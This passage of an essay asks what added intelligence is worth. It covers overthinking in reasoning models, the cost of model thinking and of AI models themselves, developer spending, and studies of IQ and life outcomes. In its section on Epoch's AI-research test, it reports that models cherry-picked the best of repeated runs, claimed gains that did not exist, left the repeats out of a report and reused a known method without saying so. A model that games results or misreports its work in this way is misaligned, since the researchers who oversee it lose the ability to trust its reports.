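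Ghosal and colleagues suspect that even the early gains are an illusion. Extra thinking might make a model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. Some added variety lets a model that consistently misses the right answer sometimes reach it, but too much makes right answers rare. One of the models did give more varied answers after each "Wait", as this explanation predicts. However, for a model that is right 82 percent of the time, more variety can only do harm on most questions. Users also benefit from five more correct answers in every hundred, whatever produced them.

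The researchers got better results from the same number of tokens by having the model attempt each problem several times from the beginning and taking the most common answer. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, this was up to 22 percent more accurate than one long attempt. If each of five attempts has a 70 percent chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 84 percent of the time. However, attempts by the same model often share a mistake, which makes voting less useful.

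### Easy questions that long reasoning spoils

Larger models can also get worse with more thinking. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, reads up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, every model was nearly perfect. As Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. The models apparently tried to use everything in the question, which may explain the drop. In their written reasoning, they often considered the simple answer and then went back to the probabilities.

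OpenAI's o3 did better, and its accuracy stayed steady when the researchers set it to reason more about the fruit. When the distractions were pieces of computer code, its accuracy improved with more reasoning, although it started from a lower level. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 also stayed steady on both versions with more reasoning.

Gema and colleagues also tested the models with no set reasoning length. They asked each question five times and compared the shortest answers with the longest. On the fruit question with five distractions, R1's accuracy was about 70 percent in its shortest answers and 30 percent in its longest. Even o3 did slightly worse in its longer answers. Because the question was the same each time, its difficulty cannot explain the gap. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case cutting the working short would not help.

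Longer reasoning also hurt performance on some harder tasks. When the models predicted students' grades, it often led them to rely on details that looked relevant but were not. A few worked examples largely corrected this, so the models had lacked information. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, all the models did worse with longer reasoning in at least some tests.

These tasks show that large models can overthink, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the large models stayed highly accurate as they reasoned for longer. One of those tests was the same set of school problems on which Ghosal's small models got worse when they were repeatedly prompted with "Wait".

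### Putting a price on each stretch of thinking

An agent should stop thinking before its accuracy peaks if the last gains aren't worth the extra computation. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional stretch of thinking helped, and proposed scoring models on both accuracy and computation, with an adjustable weight on computation. They also used the word "Wait" to extend the models' reasoning, and cut it off at a set length.

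The first two columns below give their results for a version of R1 on 60 competition problems. The other two are based on the rule that a computation is worth doing if it improves the decision by more than it costs, with an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or one cent per thousand.

| Tokens of thinking | Problems solved | Gain per extra 1,000 tokens | Value of a right answer at which the extra thinking breaks even |
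|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 28.2% to 37.8% | 6.4 points | $0.16 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 37.8% to 46.5% | 4.4 points | $0.23 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 46.5% to 50.2% | 1.9 points | $0.54 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 50.2% to 53.8% | 1.8 points | $0.56 |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | 53.8% to 55.8% | 0.5 points | $2.00 |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 55.8% to 54.9% | −0.2 points | None |

The best thinking budget is 4,000 tokens for someone who values a right answer at 40 cents, 8,000 at $1, and 12,000 at $3. A budget of 16,000 isn't worth it for anyone, because the extra thinking makes the answers slightly worse. For most users, cost is a reason to stop well before answers start to get worse.

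The best stopping point also depends on the problem. On another set of mathematics problems, rated by difficulty, accuracy on the easiest peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest kept rising up to about 8,000. A single limit for every question therefore wastes computation on the easy ones or stops too early on the hard ones. On difficult science questions, accuracy peaked at about 10,000 tokens.

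The smaller differences in this study are unreliable. With 60 problems and one answer to each, a score can change only in steps of 1.7 percentage points, so it is unclear how the score could have fallen by 0.9. The study also reports that after 12,000 tokens, 79 right answers turned wrong and only 24 wrong ones turned right, which would have lowered the score by far more than 0.9 points. The steep decline in the gains is more believable than the exact point where they turn negative.

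Zhou and colleagues checked whether the decline came from forcing the model to continue. In 312 cases where it wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to, accuracy also fell with length. But a model tends to write more about harder problems, and it would get more of those wrong however long it thought. Gema's comparison avoids this problem by using five answers to the same question, so difficulty stays constant.

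The researchers also read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong. In 54, the model had explicitly reconsidered its answer and rejected it. In one problem, for example, it had correctly counted 220 possibilities after 4,000 tokens, then decided it might have counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. In 16 other cases, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake while using it.

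### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

After a model reaches the right answer, more thinking can waste computation or lead it to a wrong answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Thinking Past the Answer* by cutting off a model's working after each step and making it answer immediately. If the model was right at some step, the thinking after that step counted as wasteful when the final answer was also right, and harmful when it was wrong.

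Most of the tests used questions about pictures and diagrams, and the models could often have answered correctly without written reasoning. On one general test, a model called VL-Rethinker scored 62.7 percent when it answered at once and 63.0 percent after its usual reasoning. But on a test of mathematics with diagrams, reasoning raised the score of a model called R1-VL from 26.2 to 52.8 percent. Whether reasoning is worthwhile can therefore depend more on the task than on the amount of reasoning.

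If the models had always stopped at their first right answer, their accuracy would have been nearly 10 percentage points higher on average, a larger gain than they got from their training in reasoning. But stopping a model this way requires already knowing the answer, and the method also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random at each of five steps on a question with four options would hit the right answer at some point 76 percent of the time, but would finish on it only 25 percent of the time.

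Caldarella and colleagues reply that if guessing explained the result, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. It affected 11 percent of those questions and 24 percent of questions with open answers. The two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 10 points comes from guessing, but it is unlikely to be all of it.

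Methods that make models stop earlier reduced wasteful overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. A shorter limit saves money on every question, but to avoid harm the model must recognise when it is already right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes research in which models rarely changed their answers when they re-examined them. If so, waste may be more common than harm.

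### Whether the newest models still overthink

The models in these experiments mostly date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, relays a similar statement from Anthropic about a model it released in September. Developers therefore seem to have reduced the waste. Neither announcement describes a test in which a new model answers the same questions with more and more reasoning, which would reveal harmful overthinking.

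The cost of extra effort can rise much faster than the improvement. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), he reports that Astra's drawing cost about 12 cents on the "high" effort setting, 18 cents on the next and 89 cents on "max". The 89-cent pelican has layered feathers and a red scarf, but the 12-cent one already has a clear riding pose. One drawing at each setting is only anecdotal evidence, and some people would pay the extra 77 cents for the added detail. Nothing suggests that the extra effort made the drawing worse.

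### AI that tries to improve AI

The cost claim is about an agent that makes itself smarter, so the most relevant use of more thinking and better models is AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen. The human method, called SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, no internet access, and 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips that train AI. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

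On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied parts of earlier methods it had access to. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements outside the task, Sol's share was 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the model's report. Both models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

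They also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten runs will usually look good even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten will be about a point and a half above average. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol's report left the repeats out. The researchers had to check everything, which adds to the work of using AI for this.

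Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore struggled to carry out someone else's good idea, as well as to come up with their own.

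The test is weaker evidence about whether such research is worth buying. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of matching SDPO, two attempts would both fail 64 percent of the time, and a company might still spend a few thousand dollars on a chance like that. The human method was also a published success, and nobody counted what people had spent on ideas that failed. Forethought's r compares improvements in software with the research that went into them, on the assumption that AI can do the research. Epoch's results suggest that in mid-2026 leading models could not yet do all of it alone.

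They could already do some of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. That work used known methods, whereas Epoch asked for a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the GPT-5.6 family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Checking proposed changes may be the most expensive part of improving an AI system. A Chinese survey of the field, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), cites a study of self-improving systems in which testing the changes took between 75 and 94 percent of the total cost. If so, a model that could propose changes for free would reduce the cost by at most a quarter, just as faster thinking cannot shorten the waiting in a research project. The survey also describes an AI agent that raised its score on a programming test from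 60.0 to 85.6 percent by revising the software around its model, such as its tools and memory, without changing the model itself. Such improvements avoid the expense of training a new model, but they may run out sooner.

### Where extra computation paid off

In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running an Anthropic model that is not public, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified it. The computer scientist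 Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

Anyone who checked that run after two days would have found no proof and might have stopped it. The gains from more thinking shrink fairly smoothly when averaged over many competition problems, but on one hard problem the whole gain can come at the end. The rule that an agent has to look more than one step ahead therefore applies here, and the decision is harder because a run's progress so far may not show whether it will ever succeed.

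More intelligence has produced other successes too. AI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication after people had made only tiny improvements for decades. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) compares two models on making every page of a web application load faster. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while its predecessor made smaller improvements that also changed how the application behaved. Companies choose which successes to announce and seldom publish failed runs, so these examples show that more intelligence can be well worth its cost, but not how often it is.

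Mathematical proofs also have an advantage over most other work because a program can check whether they are correct. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will discard the failures. Further attempts may waste money, but they don't affect a proof the checker has already accepted. Ordinary questions have no such checker, so a model may discard the right answer. In Epoch's experiment, a noisy score even made useless methods look like improvements.

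Chess results can also be checked perfectly, since the rules determine who has won. Kruel asked about self-taught chess six years before AlphaZero, and he treated the lack of such a program as evidence about how hard self-improvement is. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by David Silver and colleagues (2017), AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training.

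Those four hours required about 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games, so the training was quick but not cheap. The resulting program needed to examine only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, though it did much more calculation on each. A better model had partly replaced a longer search, and DeepMind had to pay for the training only once. Kruel's question is a reminder that the absence of a success doesn't prove that it would cost too much.

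### What the best model costs

People who use AI at work have to decide how much intelligence to pay for every day. In late 2026, the leading American companies were charging these prices:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

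Astra's tokens cost 80 times as much as Luna's. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes the cheaper models as suited to common tasks that need less intelligence, such as extracting facts from documents.

The best model sometimes adds very little over a less expensive one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a programming test on which Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Suppose Sol costs $1 per task, Astra costs $5, and half a point means one more success in 200 tasks. Using Astra for all 200 tasks would then cost $800 more than using Sol and produce one extra success.

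When buyers can check the work, they can do better than using one model for everything. If Sol succeeds at 80 percent of a firm's tasks, the firm can try Sol first and use Astra only for the failures. This costs $2 per task on average instead of $5.

The price of a token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same listed prices, yet OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work at 5 percent of the cost. Fable must have used many more tokens or more expensive settings. No single model is best at everything, either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software.

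Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. For those tasks, more intelligence is not worth its cost today, at least to the people paying. But their test covers fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and the top score was only 19.3 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Better models would still have plenty to add in jobs like these.

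The same level of intelligence also gets cheaper quickly. Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens, and a few weeks after its release Anthropic introduced Opus 5.5, which does most work about as well for $20. A buyer who pays for the best model is often paying to have that intelligence early. A few weeks may be worth a great deal to a company racing a competitor to a new drug, but a company sorting old invoices can wait for the cheaper model.

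Some buyers prefer a cheaper model even when a better one is available. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), American firms including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor are adopting Chinese open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make them work. The best of these models are some months behind the American leaders, but they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for many purposes. The story's figures come from politicians who regard the trend as a security risk and want to limit it, so they had a reason to stress its extent. Intelligence is also only part of the choice, since a firm might pay more for a model it can adapt than for a slightly cleverer one.

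### What developers spend and earn

Developers are buying far more intelligence than any of their customers do. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion. Much of that money pays for computers that run existing models for customers rather than for building smarter ones.

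Revenue from AI is large so far but does not yet cover the costs. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic was spending about $1.03 for each dollar it earned, and OpenAI about $2.09. A company growing this fast can make sense of a loss, because it is paying for computers and research now and hopes to earn the money back later.

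Spending of this kind is evidence of what developers expect from better models, and they could be wrong. They have to order chips and build data centres long before they know what the next model will be able to do. If people in the industry overrate intelligence, they will overspend on it, so the amount they spend can't show that they aren't overrating it.

Even a profit would not show that the latest improvement was worth its cost. Suppose a model that costs $5 billion to develop would earn $20 billion, and one that costs $10 billion would earn $22 billion. Both would be very profitable, but the second $5 billion would bring in only another $2 billion. The developer may still need to spend the extra money if customers would otherwise leave for a rival, as with the two firms competing for one contract. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue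 will come mainly from industries where the most advanced models bring high returns. If that is right, a small lead could be worth a lot to whoever has it.

These are also the developers' decisions, not the AI's. A developer weighs revenue, its position against competitors and whatever risks it chooses to consider. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and ten days later it released Opus 5.5. A model with goals of its own would value revenue only as far as it helped with those goals. It would also have to consider the danger Salib described, that its successor might have different goals. Developers often train a new model because they want it to behave differently from the old one.

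## How human ability relates to success in life

People can't buy a higher IQ the way a company can pay for a more intelligent AI model, so researchers study the effects of intelligence by comparing the lives of people who already differ in ability. Some writers think that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120, or even starts to do harm. If they are right, someone with an IQ of 125 would have no reason to raise it, even for free.

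General mental ability is what scores on different cognitive tests have in common. Psychologists usually report it as IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 9 percent score above 120.

### How a cohort study works

The 1970 British Cohort Study follows people born in England, Scotland and Wales in a single week of that year. At age ten, they took eight tests, including reading, maths, spelling and remembering digits. In *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, Gladstone and Barrett (2023) found that a single factor accounted for 56 percent of the variation in these scores. They used this factor as their measure of general ability and compared it with people's finances at age 46.

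A good salary at 46 cannot have caused a high test score at ten, but the two could share a cause. Children from richer families tended to score higher, and they may have had other advantages later. Researchers can adjust for family income and parents' education, but not for advantages that nobody recorded. Cohort studies also lose participants over time. Nearly 12,900 children took at least one of the tests, and Gladstone and Barrett had complete data for 5,858 of them, who as a group had scored somewhat above average as children.

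The tests may measure more than intelligence, too. Borghans (2016) found that grades and achievement tests generally predict life outcomes better than purer intelligence tests do, because they also capture aspects of personality. A child who concentrates and checks the answers will score higher than an equally clever child who doesn't, and may also do better at work later.

### What a correlation means in practice

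Researchers usually report the link between ability and an outcome as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.3 between IQ and income means that people one standard deviation above the mean in IQ average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in income. The table shows what this implies if both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Typical rank on the outcome of someone with an IQ of 115 | Chance that the higher scorer of two people does better | Share of the variation that ability accounts for |
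|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54th percentile | 53% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 62nd percentile | 60% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 69th percentile | 67% | 25% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the lower scorer of two people has a one-in-three chance of doing better. A test with that correlation could still be very useful to an employer hiring hundreds of people, who needs to be right only on average.

A correlation does not show whether more ability keeps helping at the top. Suppose people with IQs of 85, 100 and 115 earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 on average. If income keeps rising at the same rate, people with an IQ of 130 will earn £50,000. If they earn £45,000, the returns are diminishing but still positive. If they earn £40,000, the extra 15 points add nothing, and if they earn £35,000, either the extra points reduce income or something that goes with them does.

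Researchers distinguish these cases by fitting a straight line and then a curve to the data, and measuring how much more of the variation the curve accounts for.

### Four cohorts and no threshold

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for levels of ability at which the relationship between ability and life outcomes changes. They used data on 48,558 people from four cohort studies: one in Britain, one in Wisconsin that began in 1957, and two national American studies that began in 1979 and 1997. The outcomes included education, income, health, body mass index, depression, well-being and social life.

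Brown and colleagues found that higher ability in youth was associated with better results on most outcomes. Some of the links were close to zero, while the strongest explained about a quarter of the variation, a correlation of about 0.5. Allowing for curved relationships explained only another 0.1 percent on average, and nearly all the curves were too small to matter or did not reappear in other cohorts or later surveys. The researchers found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping and no support for any downside, and concluded that greater ability is "virtually never detrimental".

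The 0.1 percent figure is better evidence against harm than against a plateau, because so few people score at the top. Suppose each standard deviation of ability raises an outcome by 0.3 standard deviations up to an IQ of 120 and has no effect above that. A simple curve would then account for only about 0.1 percent more of the variation than a straight line, so even a complete plateau could look unimportant by this measure. If the outcome instead fell above 120 as steeply as it had risen, the curve would account for about 0.5 percent more. Researchers can detect even the smaller bend in cohorts this large, but they need to see it in more than one cohort to be confident that it is real.

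Very high scores are also hard to study because they are rare. Among 48,558 typical people, about 4,400 would have an IQ above 120 but only about 66 would have one above 145, so researchers have also studied gifted children separately. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which links early test scores to rare achievements such as patents, publications and university tenure. According to *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, higher ability goes with better academic results even within the top 1 percent. The same article discusses a minimum level of ability below which students may do badly in very difficult courses even if they get good grades elsewhere, though there is still little evidence for it.

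A curve can also peak in the middle without showing that high ability is harmful. Gladstone and Barrett found that most financial outcomes moved in one direction as ability rose, but people with low and high scores both had less debt than those in between. (They left out mortgages and credit card bills paid off each month.) They suggest that low scorers may find it harder to borrow, while high scorers earn enough not to need to.

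Highly intelligent people don't seem to have worse mental health than others, though this is where people most often expect intelligence to have a downside. PsyPost's *Adolescent cognitive scores and schooling linked to adult mental health outcomes* reports that, in Norwegian population data, men with the highest scores were not more prone to anxiety and depression. Czerwinski (2025) notes that studies comparing gifted people with others generally find that the gifted have the same average mental health or better. Surveys of members of high-IQ societies have suggested that very intelligent people are more prone to anxiety and depression, but those members chose to join, and clever people who feel isolated may be more likely to do so. In *Childhood cognitive ability and self-harm and suicide in later life*, higher childhood ability went with a lower risk of self-harm but made no difference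 to the risk of suicide.

### Whether the highest earners are the cleverest

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where young men used to take a cognitive test before military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later pay. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Men in the most prestigious jobs showed a similar but weaker plateau.

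Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected this because luck and family background affect careers. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the reasoning, which draws on a model by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely, as when a lucky first job leads to a better one. Extremely skilled people are rare, and luck can't improve their results much. Moderately skilled people are so much more common that the lucky ones can outnumber the extremely skilled at the very top.

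However, the Swedish result does not show that ability stops paying. It shows how clever men are at each level of pay, whereas someone who wants to know if ability pays needs to know how much men earn at each level of ability. The two can give different answers. Imagine 1,000 men, of whom 100 have high ability:

| | Ordinary pay | High pay | Top pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men with high ability | 50 | 40 | 10 |
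| 900 other men | 840 | 40 | 20 |

Half of the men on high pay have high ability, but only a third of those on top pay do. Still, a man with high ability has a 10 percent chance of reaching top pay, compared with about 2 percent for other men. Ability helps at every stage, even though the best-paid group is less able than the one below it.

The plateau was also absent in neighbouring countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using pay at the same ages, 35 to 45. The results closely resembled the Swedish ones for the lower 90 percent of earners, but above that point average ability rose faster instead of levelling off. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 68th percentile of ability, and men in the top percentile were at about the 80th. In each year, the Finnish wage data gave everyone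 in the top 1 percent the same figure, which should have made a rise at the top harder to see.

Terviö also found that men's earnings rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, then slightly faster. Scores on a personality test, which covered traits such as self-confidence, had much the same relationship with pay. However, some men with high ability scores earned very little.

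Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, found the same pattern in Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) welcomed the result as similar to a claim in a book by the blog's author, that the top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. But men in the top percentile of earnings scored only about one standard deviation above the median earner, a level that about one person in six reaches. The top 1 percent of earners is also a much broader group than the leading people in each field, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the book's claim.

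Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö suggested that the countries might separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that some future high earners in Sweden might not have tried hard on the test. Terviö could not think of an economic reason why the link between ability and top earnings would differ so much between two such similar countries. The Swedish plateau may well be real, but it is weak evidence for a general limit on the value of ability.

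### Leaders who may be too clever for their teams

Better evidence of a peak comes from how people rate their managers. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), 379 middle managers working in 30 countries took a short IQ test, and people who worked with them rated their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

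The researchers had predicted a peak using a theory that Simonton published in 1985. It holds that leaders need followers who understand them and can be challenged by anyone cleverer. If people can understand a leader up to 15 IQ points above them, then in a group with an average IQ of 100, a leader with an IQ of 118 has potential followers in the 31 percent of people who score between 103 and 118. Only 12 percent are cleverer and so potential rivals, which leaves a difference of 19 percentage points. A leader with an IQ of 130 has almost no rivals, but only 14 percent of the group are potential followers, so the difference falls to 11 points. A leader with an IQ of 100 has more rivals than followers.

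In this theory, the best IQ for a leader is about 18 points above the group's average. Antonakis and colleagues put the average for the managers' staff at about 106, so the theory predicted a peak at 124. The peak they found was not significantly different. A prediction made in advance is more convincing than a curve noticed in the data afterward, but the theory makes some severe assumptions. Real understanding does not end abruptly at a gap of 15 IQ points, and an intelligent leader may be able to explain a complicated idea simply.

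The sample could also create a misleading curve. Companies promote people for many reasons, so a manager with a modest IQ probably has other strengths, such as tact or energy. A very clever manager may have needed fewer of these strengths to get the job. The analysis allowed for differences in personality, age and sex, but not for everything that might lead to promotion. Among people in general, high intelligence might not harm leadership.

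Even if the peak is real, it concerns how others see leaders, not what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues mention research in which more brilliant American presidents seem to have performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins. Antonakis also told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic jobs, where people judge a leader mainly on results. In the theory, the best IQ for a leader depends on the team, so someone too clever to lead one group could be right for another. An unusually able person might do best to look for abler colleagues.

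### The dispute over job performance

Employers have used intelligence tests for about a century. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined the results of many studies and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. As late as 2018, Leutner and Chamorro-Premuzic cited that figure in *Stronger Together* and called the consistency of intelligence tests as predictors of career success "unparalleled".

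Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimated correlation between ability and job performance to 0.31. Most of the dispute is about a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only the applicants who score highest on a test, its employees will differ less in ability than the applicants did. Motivation and experience will then account for a larger share of the differences in their work, so ability will correlate less strongly with performance among employees than it would have if the firm had hired everyone. When applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, the correction raises a correlation of 0.30 among employees to about 0.43 among applicants.

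That correction makes sense for a firm that hired people by their test scores. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that about 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the same test to hire them, so their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. Earlier reviews had taken a large correction from the other studies and applied it to all of them.

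*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and denies that the true correlation is much lower. An employer who never uses an IQ test may still select for intelligence indirectly, for example by choosing people with more education, which correlates at about 0.5 with intelligence according to Leutner and Chamorro-Premuzic. However, this kind of selection has a fairly small effect on the correlation between intelligence and performance. If a firm hired only the most educated tenth of its applicants, and education were related to performance only through intelligence, a correlation of 0.33 among the applicants would still be 0.30 among those hired. Sackett and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument unless firms select for intelligence much more strictly than this.

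Researchers on both sides also correct for unreliable measures of performance, which are usually supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and this noise makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 (where 1 would be perfect), the correction raises a correlation from 0.24 to 0.31.

In *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015), the psychologists Ken Richardson and Sarah Norgate argued that the uncorrected correlations were much lower than the published ones, that many of the original studies were old and of doubtful quality, and that supervisors' ratings were a poor measure of how well people worked. A statistical correction for random disagreement between supervisors can't remove a prejudice they share. If supervisors rate employees more highly for sounding clever, the correlation will overstate how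 much intelligence improves the work.

By 2023, Sackett and colleagues had lowered their estimate further, to 0.23. Of two applicants, the one who scores higher on an intelligence test has a 67 percent chance of doing the job better by the 1998 estimate, 60 percent by the 2022 estimate and 57 percent by the latest. The value of a test also varies from job to job. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, now have the highest average correlation with job performance, at 0.42. A later paper, *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, accepts that earlier research considerably overestimated how well the tests predict performance, though defenders of the old figure still disagree.

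A lower correlation means that ability helps less on average, not that it stops helping above some level. Gladstone and Barrett cite an analysis that found a curved relationship between ability and job performance in only 5 or 6 percent of studies. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5 percent of studies would show a curve by chance alone.

### What these comparisons leave out

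Studies of human ability mostly measure benefits. Cohort studies can help to estimate how much 15 more IQ points would add to someone's pay, but not what that person would lose in exchange, because nobody in them gave anything up for a higher score at age ten. By contrast, the fruit flies that learned better had shorter lives, so an experimenter could see what they had lost.

Even the benefit of higher intelligence is uncertain, because people with high IQ scores differ from others in more than intelligence. An adult whose IQ rose by 15 points overnight would not gain the schooling and connections that people with such scores tend to have. Benefiting from the higher IQ may also take time and money. In *Evolving Returns to Personality*, Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) used data on half a million Finnish men and found that cognitive ability led to more education and high-paying jobs, while extraversion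 led to less education and more work experience. Comparing only the men's salaries at 40 would ignore what the more educated men could have earned while they were studying.

The benefit of an ability can also change while people's abilities stay the same. Izadi and Tuhkuri found that the value of cognitive skills in the Finnish job market fell between 2001 and 2015, while the value of other skills rose, mainly because extraversion became more valuable.

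People compete for some of their income. If the cleverer of two candidates gets a promotion, researchers will find that intelligence raised her pay, but society benefits only if she does the job better than the other candidate would have. Pay can also understate what able people contribute. Terviö cites research in which about 7 percent of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. An invention can be worth far more to everyone else than the inventor earns from it.

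Extending any of these results to minds far outside the human range is also risky. IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure an amount of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 130 scored higher than about 98 percent of people, but is not 30 percent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. The scale has no meaningful score for a machine that can solve problems no person can. The people studied also worked at human speed in jobs designed for people, so their careers are a poor guide to what a much faster machine could achieve.

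## What people believe intelligence achieves

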